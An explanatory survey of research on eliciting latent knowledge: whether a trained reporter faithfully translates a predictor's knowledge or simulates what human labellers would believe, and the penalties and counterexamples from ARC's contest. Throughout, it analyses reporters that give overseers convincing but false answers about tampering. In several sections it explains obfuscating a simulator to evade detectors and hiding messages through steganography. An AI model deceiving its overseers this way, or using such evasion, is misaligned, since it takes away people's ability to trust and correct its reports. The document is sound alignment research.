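The two systems share everything else, so the question is whether c is longer than W, given that W must be consistent with W′. Christiano's main observation was that W′ and c together mostly imply W. Translating every history in W′ with c, while keeping its probability, gives a world model in human terms. Choosing c is therefore an indirect way of choosing W. If people acquired W by something like a search for simple models that predict well, specifying W directly is already close to the shortest way. There is no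 particular reason for the indirect way to be as short, so he thought it very plausible that the bad system would be simpler.

The observation also weakens the comparison with a dictionary. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest description of x for someone who already has y. Then

K(W | W′) ≤ K(c | W′) + K(mistakes) + a constant,

where "mistakes" means the corrections that turn an accurate translation of W′ into what people actually believe, including their ignorance about the memory reads. A human-language dictionary and the predictor's encyclopaedia are together enough to write most of the human encyclopaedia. A simulator could store the dictionary and the corrections, so a translator for all human concepts can't be shorter than it by much more than the corrections. A translator for one question still can, because its dictionary has only a few entries.

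Christiano was not very confident in his comparison and wrote that the whole argument felt "kind of shaky". He saw two ways it might fail. Including c might shorten the description of W by at least the length of c, or c might be short once W, W′ and some consistency conditions between them are given. He found the second a bit implausible, but it leads to probably the strongest reply to the argument.

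### Specifying the translator by search

Suppose that faithfulness has a definition, in the form of a test F that takes a map and the two world models and passes only the faithful map. A translator then doesn't have to contain c. It can contain the instruction to go through all possible maps from the shortest to the longest and use the first one that passes F. This gives an inequality in the other direction:

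K(c | W′) ≤ K(W | W′) + K(F) + a constant.

The length of W given W′ is never much more than the length of W alone, and F is the same for every predictor. So the right-hand side doesn't have to grow with the predictor, even if c would be extremely long when written out in full. The simulator also has to specify W, so the translator is longer than the simulator by at most the length of F plus a constant.

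In the Game of Life, the translator could search for cell patterns that match the behavior described in the table, such as a pattern of 13 cells that travels along rows or columns at speed 2. Programs already find large moving patterns this way. Suppose the test and the search instructions take 300 bits. For objects 1,000 cells wide, the translator's length falls from 5,000,000 bits to about 2,400, compared with 2,100 for the simulator. The translator is 300 bits longer than the simulator at every object size. If several patterns fit a row of the table, the translator can store a few more bits to specify which one, or choose the one most common in the predictor's model.

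Christiano and colleagues propose something similar as a training method. Part of the reporter would specify only a family of functions, and training would search that family for a member that fits what people know. If a few facts are enough to identify diamonds, the reporter could get the remaining facts right without storing them, whereas the simulator has to store them all. If half of the Game of Life table were enough to identify the patterns, the translator would need about 1,300 bits plus the sizes and would be shorter than the simulator.

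The reply implies that if c could grow without limit even given both world models, no finite test could single out the faithful map for every predictor. No general rule, however long, could then define what makes a translation faithful.

That conflicts with a hope in the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that a team of people with AI assistants could follow, given enough time, to recognise the faithful map for any predictor. Such a team would be a finite test, so "the first map this team would accept" is a description of bounded length. It picks out the faithful map unless the team would accept a wrong one earlier in the list.

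### What the search leaves open

Specifying the translator through a search keeps its description short, but finding it takes a lot of computation. There are about 2^1,000,000 maps that take a million bits to describe, so nobody could test them one at a time. Gradient descent might search far more efficiently, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. Christiano and colleagues suggest an architecture in which the reporter does its long computation once, before it receives the situation it must answer questions about. The penalty would then apply to the instructions for the search, not the map it finds. The amount of computation the two reporters need to answer a question is a separate issue.

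Even a constant gap can decide the outcome. If the labels are perfect and both reporters fit them equally well, a strict penalty will select the simulator even if its advantage is only a few bits. But a constant gap is much easier to overcome than a growing one. A label that the translator gets right and the simulator confidently gets wrong is worth about ten bits, so 30 such labels would offset a gap of 300 bits, but a gap of five million bits would take half a million. People have no reliable way to produce even a few such labels.

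The reply's largest gap is that nobody has the test F, which must reject the human simulator. Otherwise, the search will return the indirect map c* whenever c* comes first. Christiano and colleagues call this the main difficulty with their version. Training could in principle learn a suitable family of functions, so that designers wouldn't have to write one by hand, but Christiano and colleagues say it isn't clear that such a family exists.

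Bad translators can pass simple tests. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers requiring the translation to commute with the dynamics, so that translating a state and then advancing it gives the same result as advancing it and then translating. A map that sends every state to the empty grid passes, because an empty grid stays empty. If the test also penalises uncertain predictions, it favours maps into whatever parts of the human model are most predictable. In an extreme case, the map could encode the whole world as a computer inside the human's model that calculates exactly what the map will output next.

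The faithful map can do worse than these. The humans in that example don't know about glider guns, patterns that keep producing gliders, and see them as ordinary soup. A faithful translator would tell them that a billion gliders are about to emerge from the soup. Their model gives this almost zero probability, so the translator would score very badly on a test of agreement with that model.

A later attempt defines an object by what it explains. In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like. They also have a model that reproduces the correlation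 by filling a grid with random cells and running the game's rules.

The proposal is to look inside this model for an argument that explains the correlation. Treating all cells as independent gives no correlation. A better argument starts with how often a random grid contains the five cells of a glider, which is at about 0.004% of positions. Often nothing blocks the glider, so it passes A and, 100 steps later, B. To tell whether a new case involves a glider, the scientists check whether the events in this argument happened in that case.

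This is a promising form for F, because the scientists specify only a correlation and a general rule for finding explanations, and neither gets longer if gliders have more cells. But other things can occasionally produce the same readings, so the scientists need a way to exclude them. The Center originally hoped that the simplest argument accounting for most of the correlation would leave out the rare causes. It now thinks this doesn't always work. Its newer, stricter rule treats a case as a possible fake if any argument accounts for nearly all of the correlation in training without covering that case.

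The stricter rule can also reject real gliders. The argument in the example covers only gliders that form at random when the grid starts, so the rule would flag a glider that comes from a gun as an anomaly. The scientists could try to define a glider as the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would leave out how it formed. The Alignment Research Center has not made this idea precise enough to evaluate and is unsure whether it will work.

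## How much computation it takes to simulate the human labeller

The length of a reporter's description doesn't determine how long the reporter takes to run. An instruction to try every combination on a lock takes a few words to write and perhaps years to carry out, while a table listing the answer to every question is long but quick to use. The human simulator may have a shorter description than the faithful translator and still be much slower. If so, designers could favour the translator by penalising computation time.

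Researchers call a probability distribution based on this idea a speed prior. In *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter describe it as giving low probability to strings that no program can compute efficiently. They proved that the time needed to compute their own version exactly grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. A practical training scheme would use something cruder, such as adding the reporter's running time to its loss.

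### Why simulation looks slow

A simulator must do inference over the entire human model to answer even a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator only has to look up the diamond in the predictor's state.

That lookup can be slow too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. If the translator has to read most of them, it performs about 10¹³ operations, and a simulator whose inference always took 10¹² operations would be ten times faster. The same problem arises in their Game of Life example, where the translator compares every cell of a pattern. They assume that people whose objects were larger would also make coarser observations, so the computation needed for human inference would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

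However, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation only if it can finish its inference. A realistic human model allows far too many combinations of hidden causes to weigh them all, so the simulator has to approximate, and its answers improve with more computation. The predictor has already done a lot of inference in its own model to forecast the footage, and the translator can reuse the results. A larger predictor will usually have done more inference, so the translator's advantage might keep up with the growing amount of computation needed to read the predictor's state.

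The example of the operator who knew a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software shows how quickly the computation needed for inference can grow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testing one explanation of the log takes a million operations and that the translator takes ten billion to answer a question.

| Weaknesses combined in one trick | Explanations to test | Simulator's operations |
|---|---|---|
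| 1 | 100 | 100 million |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 160 billion |
| 5 | about 75 million | about 75 trillion |

The simulator is a hundred times faster than the translator when each trick uses one weakness, but 16 times slower when each trick combines three.

### Cases that are too easy or too hard

A time penalty may not favor the translator over the simulator, because the training cases may never require difficult inference. People mostly label cases where what happened is fairly clear, and a simulator may need only modest computation to get those right. That amount depends on the human model and stays constant as the predictor grows. If the translator needs more computation as the predictor grows, it eventually becomes slower than the simulator.

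The world contains inference problems that no simulator could solve. Suppose the camera shows an encrypted message and someone asks what it said before encryption. If the key has 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a simulator that tested a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

But the predictor can't decrypt the message either. Its state contains the ciphertext, which is enough to forecast the footage, but nothing about the original text, so the translator has nothing to look up. The operator who wrote the message could label it correctly, but both reporters would do equally badly on that label. Making the inference harder therefore helps only as long as the predictor can still make it.

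The ciphertext also limits the argument in the section on labels that a simulator can spot any operator's trick that the predictor spots. That argument is more convincing if computation time isn't penalized, because under a time penalty the simulator could take too long to work out a trick that the predictor has already worked out.

### What the training data would need

For a time penalty to favour translation, the training data must include inference problems that the predictor has solved and that take a lot of computation to solve within the human model. Someone, such as an operator, must also be able to label these problems correctly. Finally, translation must save at least as much time as any other change to the simulator would.

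The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose a quick scan of the log rules out 90 of the hundred weaknesses. The remaining ten give only 120 combinations of three, so the simulator needs about 120 million operations, far fewer than the translator's ten billion. Designers would have to exclude every such shortcut, including those they haven't thought of. The predictor may well have used such a shortcut itself, and a simulator might learn the same one.

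Even so, Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage in computation. The counterexample to a length penalty requires only a predictor with a long enough translation, but this one also requires the training cases to be easy, which designers can partly control.

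Christiano and colleagues would also accept a reporter that is not completely honest. It would be enough if the reporter with the lowest loss used translation as one of its steps, because training would then have found c. For example, a reporter could read from the predictor's state which three weaknesses the operator had exploited, and then check whether a person who considered those three would agree. That takes one test instead of 161,700. The reporter would still miss a hack that relied on unknown physics, but it would contain a working translation of some facts about the camera. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any question to which translation is the answer.

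### Weighing time against length

*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical. The fastest reporter may be a lookup table that memorises the training answers and is useless for anything else. Avoiding this requires penalising length as well as time, but the translator may also be very long.

Suppose there are ten million training questions and that a table needs 100 bits for each:

| Reporter | Length in bits | Operations per question |
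|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Faithful translator | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Human simulator | 1 million | 100 billion |

If the penalty counts each operation as p bits, the translator beats the simulator when p is above about 1/11,000 and beats the table when p is below about 1. If the translator grew to a billion bits, no value of p would favour it, because it would be as long as the table and much slower. More labels would lengthen the table, and some values of p would then favour the translator again, but only if it were still faster than the simulator, which is shorter.

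Designers wouldn't know any of these numbers, so they couldn't work out which p to use. They could avoid the choice by describing each reporter as a circuit of logic gates and penalising the number of gates. Both stored information and computation take up gates, so the gate count determines how heavily each is penalised relative to the other. *Musings on the Speed Prior* considers this the best solution, but finds no clear reason why that weighting should favour the translator, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

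Penalising a circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, gives different results because gates running in parallel don't add to depth. This would greatly help a translator that reads a huge predictor, since a circuit can check whether any of 10¹³ yes-or-no values is "yes" in 44 layers of two-input gates. But a simulator could also test its 161,700 explanations in parallel and combine the results in 18 layers, so most of the computation in that search would go unpenalised. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also concludes that the outcome depends on exactly what the penalty measures, and that the penalty could favour the human simulator unless designers adjust it very carefully.

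Time penalties can also distort the translator. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a model that learns to predict spheres bouncing in a box. If the training spheres mostly hit their close neighbours, a time penalty favours a model that checks only nearby pairs for collisions, and its predictions fail once the spheres mix. A translator could similarly save time by looking for the diamond only where it has been during training. More varied training would help, but the designers would have to anticipate where a thief might put the diamond.

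### Penalising the use of late results

Another kind of time penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads. The predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs that video, but the translator can use earlier variables that describe the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which variables to read and penalizing it for all the computation that went into them.

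Suppose the predictor works through events in order and spends a billion operations on each simulated minute. A thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond in minute 5, leaving a fake screen that rips in minute 60. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" after five billion operations. The human simulator has to predict whether a person watching the whole video would notice anything, so it needs the results for all 60 minutes, which take 60 billion operations.

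The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all of the predictor's work. In one version of the scheme, the reporter receives only the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor used. It has to compute anything else it needs, and the designers penalize it for the time this takes.

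### The robber who fixes the camera first

This penalty fails because what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. When each further result adds to the penalty, a reporter does best to read the predictor's results gradually and stop as soon as it can justify an answer. It might use a fast, rough model of events to decide whether reading more is likely to change the answer enough to outweigh the added penalty.

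A faithful reporter would stop computing and answer "yes" once it had good evidence that the diamond would be in the room. But a reporter could stop sooner, on average, if it also answered "yes" whenever it had good evidence that a person would believe the diamond was there. If the labels record what people believe, this extra rule doesn't increase the training loss.

Now suppose a competent robber tampers with the camera in minute 2, so that it will always show the diamond and nobody will find a clue. The robber decides in minute 10 whether to take the diamond, and will do so only if the theft will go undetected. By the end of minute 2, it is already settled that people will see nothing wrong, but not whether the diamond will be stolen. The reporter with the extra rule reports that the diamond is safe, and never reads far enough to reach the theft.

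Training would favour the extra rule if it ever saved time on a training case. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera in the same way, fail to open the vault door and leave. The label "the diamond is there" is then correct, and the rule reaches it eight simulated minutes early, saving eight billion operations. Designers can't remove such cases, because nobody can see the tampering.

If people label only the cases they feel sure about, an even faster reporter would output "yes" once it was clear that nobody would be very confident of a theft. The tampering might also be part of the SmartVault's own plan. A planner that searches for plans that get a "yes" from the reporter would then select for tampering that makes the reporter stop computing early.

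Some entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest gave the reporter a small, fixed part of the predictor's state for each question, instead of letting it choose what to read. That could work if facts about the diamond were always in the same place, as they might be in a simulation of a grid. But a predictor could instead keep a list of statements about the world in the order it worked them out, and then nobody could know in advance where the statement about the diamond would be.

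Even though the robber fools this reporter, it is still better than a pure human simulator, because in other cases it determines what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that with better penalties of this kind, a typical bad reporter would mix translation with other tricks. Designers who knew the other tricks could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, and then use the translator without the tricks.

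Since designers usually won't know the tricks, Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalisation, which searches for information people can use. Here the search would look for whatever helps a person with AI assistants score well under the penalty. If c were part of the best strategy, the search might find it, and the same person could then use it to give honest answers. But c must be in a form people can use, which may take more computation than building it into a reporter directly.

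### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

The argument so far assumes that the simulator does all its own reasoning about people. But a strong predictor already models people, because predicting what the owner will do on camera requires some model of what the owner believes. If the reporter can read that part of the predictor, the simulator can be much shorter and faster, because it can reuse the predictor's inference just as the translator does.

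How much time the simulator saves depends on what the predictor has already computed. If the owner appears in the forecast and reacts to the footage, the predictor may already have computed what the owner believes about the diamond. If the owner is never on camera, the simulator may be able to reuse a general model of people from the predictor but still have to apply it to this video.

In his earlier writing, Christiano treated this reuse as the main example of the problem, and Yudkowsky also implicitly assumes it in his discussion of the strawberry and the button. The 2021 report puts it in an appendix, even though its authors consider it almost inevitable if designers train the predictor and reporter together. One reason is that a reporter with its own model of people is a more general counterexample, because it applies to predictors in any domain, including one that predicts protein shapes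 and represents no people.

The other reason is that a reporter that can't use the predictor's model of people could still learn its own, and a preference for simplicity might not prevent this. In most other respects, a simulator that learns its own model behaves like one that reuses the predictor's, so Christiano and colleagues expect the first kind to be the harder case and avoid techniques that work only against the second.

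### Attempts to block the reuse

One contest entrant proposed making the reporter "mind-blind" by training a separate model to predict what people believe, and a detector to reconstruct that model's internal activity from the reporter's. Training would reward the reporter for answering correctly and penalise it whenever the detector succeeded. The entrant argued that a reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, but that simulating them without leaving any trace in its internal state would be harder.

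Some proposals look for signs that a reporter is predicting what humans believe, and penalise it for them. The Alignment Research Center's general reply is that a simulator can be obfuscated, or rewritten so that its workings are unrecognisable. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the obfuscated simulator can still be simpler and faster than the translator. These proposals also penalise the faithful translator when people can see what happened, because a state that represents "the diamond is there" then also reveals that people believe it is there.

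Another approach is to train the world model with a human-sized hole in it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, analyses this approach in detail. The approach is a version of Christiano's earlier scheme, in which the faithful translator saves as much length elsewhere as it adds. The saving comes from requiring the people who fill the hole to give the same answers as the honest reporter.

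But training can use the free condition for other purposes. In one attack, the condition requires the world model to predict one half of each training input from the other half. This may determine most of the world model, including its model of how people talk, and leave the honest reporter little to save. Checking the condition on all possible inputs, not just the training data, makes this attack harder. But people wouldn't understand many of those inputs, so the condition can apply only where they should be able to answer correctly.

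That exception allows a worse attack, which the post calls "rocks for brains". If the people in the hole understand nothing, the condition never applies to them, so it is satisfied but provides no information about language. The honest reporter then saves no length, a problem the post calls "basically fatal" to that version. The post suggests limiting the condition to basic facts about the world, if someone can define these simply without using a model of people.

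Other ways of filling the hole make the world artificially simple. For instance, the people might always avoid living to a million years old, so nobody has to specify how they would behave at that age. The training data would contain no people that old, so it couldn't expose the mistake.

Even if someone fixed all these problems, the scheme would at best remove the advantage a simulator gets from reusing the predictor's model of people, and it would not affect a reporter that has its own model. In the earlier comparison, an unaided simulator took 100 billion operations per question. If the predictor grew a thousandfold and the translator's running time grew with it, the translator would take a trillion operations, and a time penalty would favour even the unaided simulator.

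## Penalties aimed at features other than size and speed

If a human simulator can be both shorter and faster than the faithful translator, designers need to penalise some other feature that distinguishes the two reporters. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues tried two such features: how closely a reporter depends on the particular predictor it reads, and how well its answers in different situations fit together.

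In its early 2022 contest for further ideas, the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it handled every counterexample published by then. To find a counterexample to a winning proposal, the judges therefore had to assume something new and pessimistic about the predictor, and these assumptions are the most informative result of the contest.

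### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is fitted to the way one predictor uses its nodes, so it will output nonsense when attached to a predictor that uses them differently. A human simulator reads only the nodes that hold the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that stores video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

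Nobody can count those predictors, so the algorithm instead searches for the simplest predictor whose forecasts, combined with the reporter's answers, look plausible to people. The penalty is the reporter's length plus the amount by which the real predictor is longer than this simplest one. A translator does well on this measure because the bits that define it also reveal a lot about how the predictor must be built.

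Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the predictor takes a million bits, the translator 100,000 and the simulator 20,000. If the simplest predictor that fits the translator takes 90,000 bits, the translator's penalty is

100,000 + (1,000,000 − 90,000) = 1,010,000.

If almost any trivial predictor fits the simulator, its penalty is about 1,020,000, so the translator wins despite being five times as long.

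The counterexample is a human simulator that stores a description of the right predictor, checks a few of the predictor's nodes before answering, and outputs nonsense if they don't match the description. This simulator works with only one predictor. In the example, its penalty is unchanged, because storing the description adds a million bits and saves a million. But if the predictor takes only 50,000 bits, the simulator's penalty is 70,000, while the translator's is at least its own length, 100,000.

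The counterexample therefore needs a predictor that has a short description but a long and slow translation. A few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms might be an example. But an accurate predictor must also specify how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that takes many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because both reporters are equally informative about how people answer questions, but they don't consider the matter settled.

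Two contest entries extended the penalty to reporters that are easy to convert for use with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that an obfuscated simulator could be hard to convert and still be simpler than the translator.

### Strange correlations

A human simulator treats each situation separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing, so its answers may fit together badly across situations. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

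Let X be the harmless-looking run of memory reads from the hacked-camera example. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe. People don't know that X matters, so they still assign 1% to tampering, and they assign 2% to the diamond looking safe.

The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor, since it reads the predicted footage. It then divides this probability as a person would. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely explanations, and that there is only a 0.5% chance that both happened. Over all inputs with X, the simulator's probabilities are therefore half of these figures:

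| Probability given X | Faithful translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6.25% |

(The 2021 report gives 0.5% for "both" under the simulator, which is the figure for cases where the diamond looks safe.)

The translator treats the two events as independent, but under the simulator they almost exclude each other. This negative correlation is spurious. It arises because a person needs only one explanation for a safe-looking diamond, while X makes safe-looking diamonds far more common than the person expects. If people consider the two events independent, the simulator's probability for "both" is q/p times what independence would give, where p is the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe and q is the human's. Here q/p is 0.04. If people overestimated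 how often the diamond looks safe, q/p would be above 1 and the correlation would be positive.

Designers can estimate p by running the reporter on many inputs, compare it with q, and penalise correlations in the direction that a simulator would produce. But the vault might actually have the resources for only one of the two actions, which would make the translator's correlation negative too, though still less negative than the simulator's.

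### A model of intermediate size

A reporter could pass this test by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them. In the example, it could report 29% for tampering, 29% for a successful defence and 8.6% for both. These figures treat the two events as independent and still imply a 50% chance that the diamond looks safe. They are badly wrong, since the predictor puts tampering at 49% and a successful defence at 1%. The adjusted answers are a little less convincing to a person looking at one case, so adjusting them lowers the total loss only if the consistency penalty falls by more than the ordinary loss rises.

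To adjust in the right direction, the reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X. Running the full predictor on many inputs would be slow, and the extra time might make translation the better option. But a much smaller model might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human model of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10¹² × N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take two billionths as much compute as one run of the predictor.

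The counterexample therefore assumes that some model slightly better than the human one finds most of the relevant human errors. This is plausible, because the intermediate model only has to have learned that diamonds look safe more often after the memory reads, not how those reads corrupt the camera.

Other consistency checks may be harder to pass. If training compares randomly chosen situations, a reporter has no information about which other answers its current answer must agree with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, which are powerful but untrusted parties trying to convince a weak verifier. Two provers who can't communicate can convince the verifier of far more than one can, because it is so difficult for them to keep false answers consistent.

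They still suspect that every check allows some false but consistent story, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. How quickly a reporter could find that story is less clear, and they call their argument about this far from conclusive. A reporter could also appear more consistent than the translator by adding correlations opposite to the simulator's. They don't know whether that ruins the approach.

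### Answers that another AI can use

Some contest entries rewarded reporters for varied answers, since a faithful translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. But a simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would consider possible. The largest group of prize-winning proposals rewarded useful answers. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state, forecasting later observations or defending the sensors, and the reporter scores well if its answers help.

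Usefulness to a person would not work as the test. The simulator has access to the whole predicted video and gives answers that fit it, so a person using ordinary human reasoning would forecast the video better from the simulator's answers than from the truth.

Rewarding a reporter for being useful to an AI encourages steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. If the reporter can phrase "the diamond is safe" in 1,024 ways, its choice of phrase can carry ten bits about the predictor's state. When people are unsure of the answer to a question, the reporter can also answer in whatever way encodes the most information. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, which requires the reporter to be useful to itself, acknowledges that hidden information is the proposal's biggest flaw.

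Designers could limit answers to "yes" or "no" and require all the answers to form one coherent story. The reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of story. It would have many to choose from, because the footage leaves many details open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers could exclude questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, many relevant details are open too, including whether any tampering occurred. The Alignment Research Center is not sure that a reporter could efficiently encode much this way. It gave prizes to these proposals because the counterexample depends on the assumption that a reporter could.

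A method of the same general form now exists for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in English and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Descriptions score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both models first learn from examples in which Claude summarises the text that led to the activity. This discourages descriptions that the second model can decode but people can't understand. Such descriptions are still possible, because later training still rewards accurate reconstruction.

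*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that the descriptions contain real information. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the essay. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a description may reflect the describing model's own assumptions. These are hard to separate from real information when the describing model and the one it describes start as copies of the same model. A human simulator would be an extreme case, since everything it adds to the footage comes from its own model of people.

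### Continuity and compression

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the $20,000 award went to Sam Marks, whose proposal uses the fact that small changes in the world should rarely change the answer. Suppose a robber repeatedly steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and goes up between two frames of the camera's footage. The translator reports a theft every time. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical. Designers could penalise a reporter whose answer changes abruptly between two nearby states of the predictor.

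Penalizing answers that jump between nearby states favors the translator only if nearby states represent similar situations. A predictor might instead store its conclusions as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the situation it describes. The translator's answers would then jump more often than the simulator's. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because small differences in the world can have large effects. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can determine which side of a ridge it is on a few seconds later.

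Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, a reporter should have difficulty predicting what a person would believe.

The counterexample moves the simulation into the compressor, which works out what a person would believe about every question in the set and encodes only those beliefs. This is the shortest code that fits the labels, and it contains no other information about the footage. It is shorter than any honest code because it can discard whatever the predictor knows that means nothing to people. But computing the best code directly would require listing every possible world, so the counterexample depends on the assumption that the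 code can be approximated with little compute. The Alignment Research Center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and simulate in others.

### Changing the predictor's mind

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. To see what would follow if the diamond had been stolen, for example, the designers look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say it was stolen. They then recompute everything that depends on the changed part, ask the reporter further questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers are plausible.

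With a translator, the smallest change should alter the predictor's representation of the diamond and have sensible consequences. A simulator instead requires changing the footage until a person would infer a theft, and the other answers may then make little sense.

A simulator could pass this test by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which the Alignment Research Center calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the simulator answers as a person would. If someone has altered the signal, the simulator decodes the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond has been stolen", and answers as a person would after being told that. Altering the signal is a smaller change than moving the diamond, so the designers' search finds it first, and the resulting answers are all plausible.

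The designers could block this if each answer depended on a few known variables, because they could then change only those. But the counterexample assumes that facts have no fixed place in the predictor.

### A sequence of reporters

All these penalties try to make the translator score better than the simulator in a direct comparison. The entries by Derek Shiller, by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and by Oam Patel avoid that comparison. The argument that the translator must eventually become longer than the simulator is about their total lengths for one very large predictor. These entrants proposed training a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, each slightly stronger than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalize the difference between each reporter and the previous one, rather than the reporter's total length.

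Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the simulator takes a million bits, the translator for M₁ takes 10,000, and each new predictor adds 5,000 bits to the translator. By the 200th predictor, the translator is longer than the simulator, so an ordinary length penalty would select the simulator. By the 1,000th, the translator is five times as long as the simulator. But at every step the choice is between adding 5,000 bits to the existing translator and replacing it with a simulator, which may take up to a million bits.

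The replacement could add much less complexity than that, because a simulator could reuse the existing translator and add only a description of people's mistakes and a method of inference. If these additions take 50,000 bits, updating the translator still adds less complexity than replacing it at every step. Replacing the translator always adds at least some fixed amount of complexity, and designers can make the steps between predictors smaller until each update adds less than that amount.

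This is the most direct answer to the growth argument, because it allows c to grow without limit. It also makes precise a view that the Alignment Research Center says is common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. But the method depends on never failing badly. A simulator needs almost no updating as predictors grow, so once training has switched to one, the penalty does not push it to switch back.

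### Discrete modes of prediction

The counterexample is a predictor that learns a completely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor could track individual cells, or it could track gliders and other objects. The Alignment Research Center calls these ways of predicting "modes", and there may be no intermediate mode between the two.

The predictor's forecasts can still change gradually. It might run both modes and average their results, giving the new mode a weight of 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on until it dominates. The translator can't grow in the same way, because the dictionary for the old mode doesn't cover the new one, so at some point it needs a second dictionary. If that dictionary takes three million bits, adding a simulator for the new mode takes fewer bits, even if it needs the full million.

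The likely result is a mixture that translates what the predictor works out in the old mode and simulates people for the rest. Whether its answer about the diamond was honest would depend on how the predictor happened to represent the theft, and the owner could not tell whether it was.

The reporter could ignore the new mode while its weight is small, but this only postpones the problem. Once the new mode detects tricks that the old one misses, the reporter has to read the new mode to report those tricks.

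A better reply is that the predictor may itself need to translate between the two modes. If it tracks gliders in most places but has to simulate one important region cell by cell, it needs a way to identify which cells make up a glider. The reporter could then use the predictor's translation from the new mode to the old one, followed by its own translation from the old mode to human concepts. The Center answers that the hard cases are already those in which translation is more complex than either mode. In those cases, the predictor could plausibly gain more by using the same bits for the new mode, until it no longer needs the old one.

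The counterexample therefore needs a new mode that has no useful intermediate stages, is hard to translate into the old mode, and improves enough to replace it. This is a lot to assume. In the Game of Life, a glider is only five cells, so a predictor that used both modes could easily translate between them. Gradient descent also changes networks in small steps, which suggests that a new mode would usually develop over many versions of the predictor, and a translator might develop with it. But a half-built mode might have no clear meaning until it was nearly finished, so the translator would have to learn most of the translation at once.

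### Thinking through human concepts

Another prize-winning idea makes translation useful to the predictor. Partway through a forecast, the predictor passes its state to the reporter, which translates it into a state of the human model. A separate AI that is very good at reasoning within the human model then works on that state. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the forecast.

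A simulator gains nothing from this help, because it can describe the situation only after the predictor has computed the footage. A translator can pass on a partly solved problem, such as where a robber will probably go next, and get useful help with it. Training for accurate forecasts should therefore favour the translator even without a penalty.

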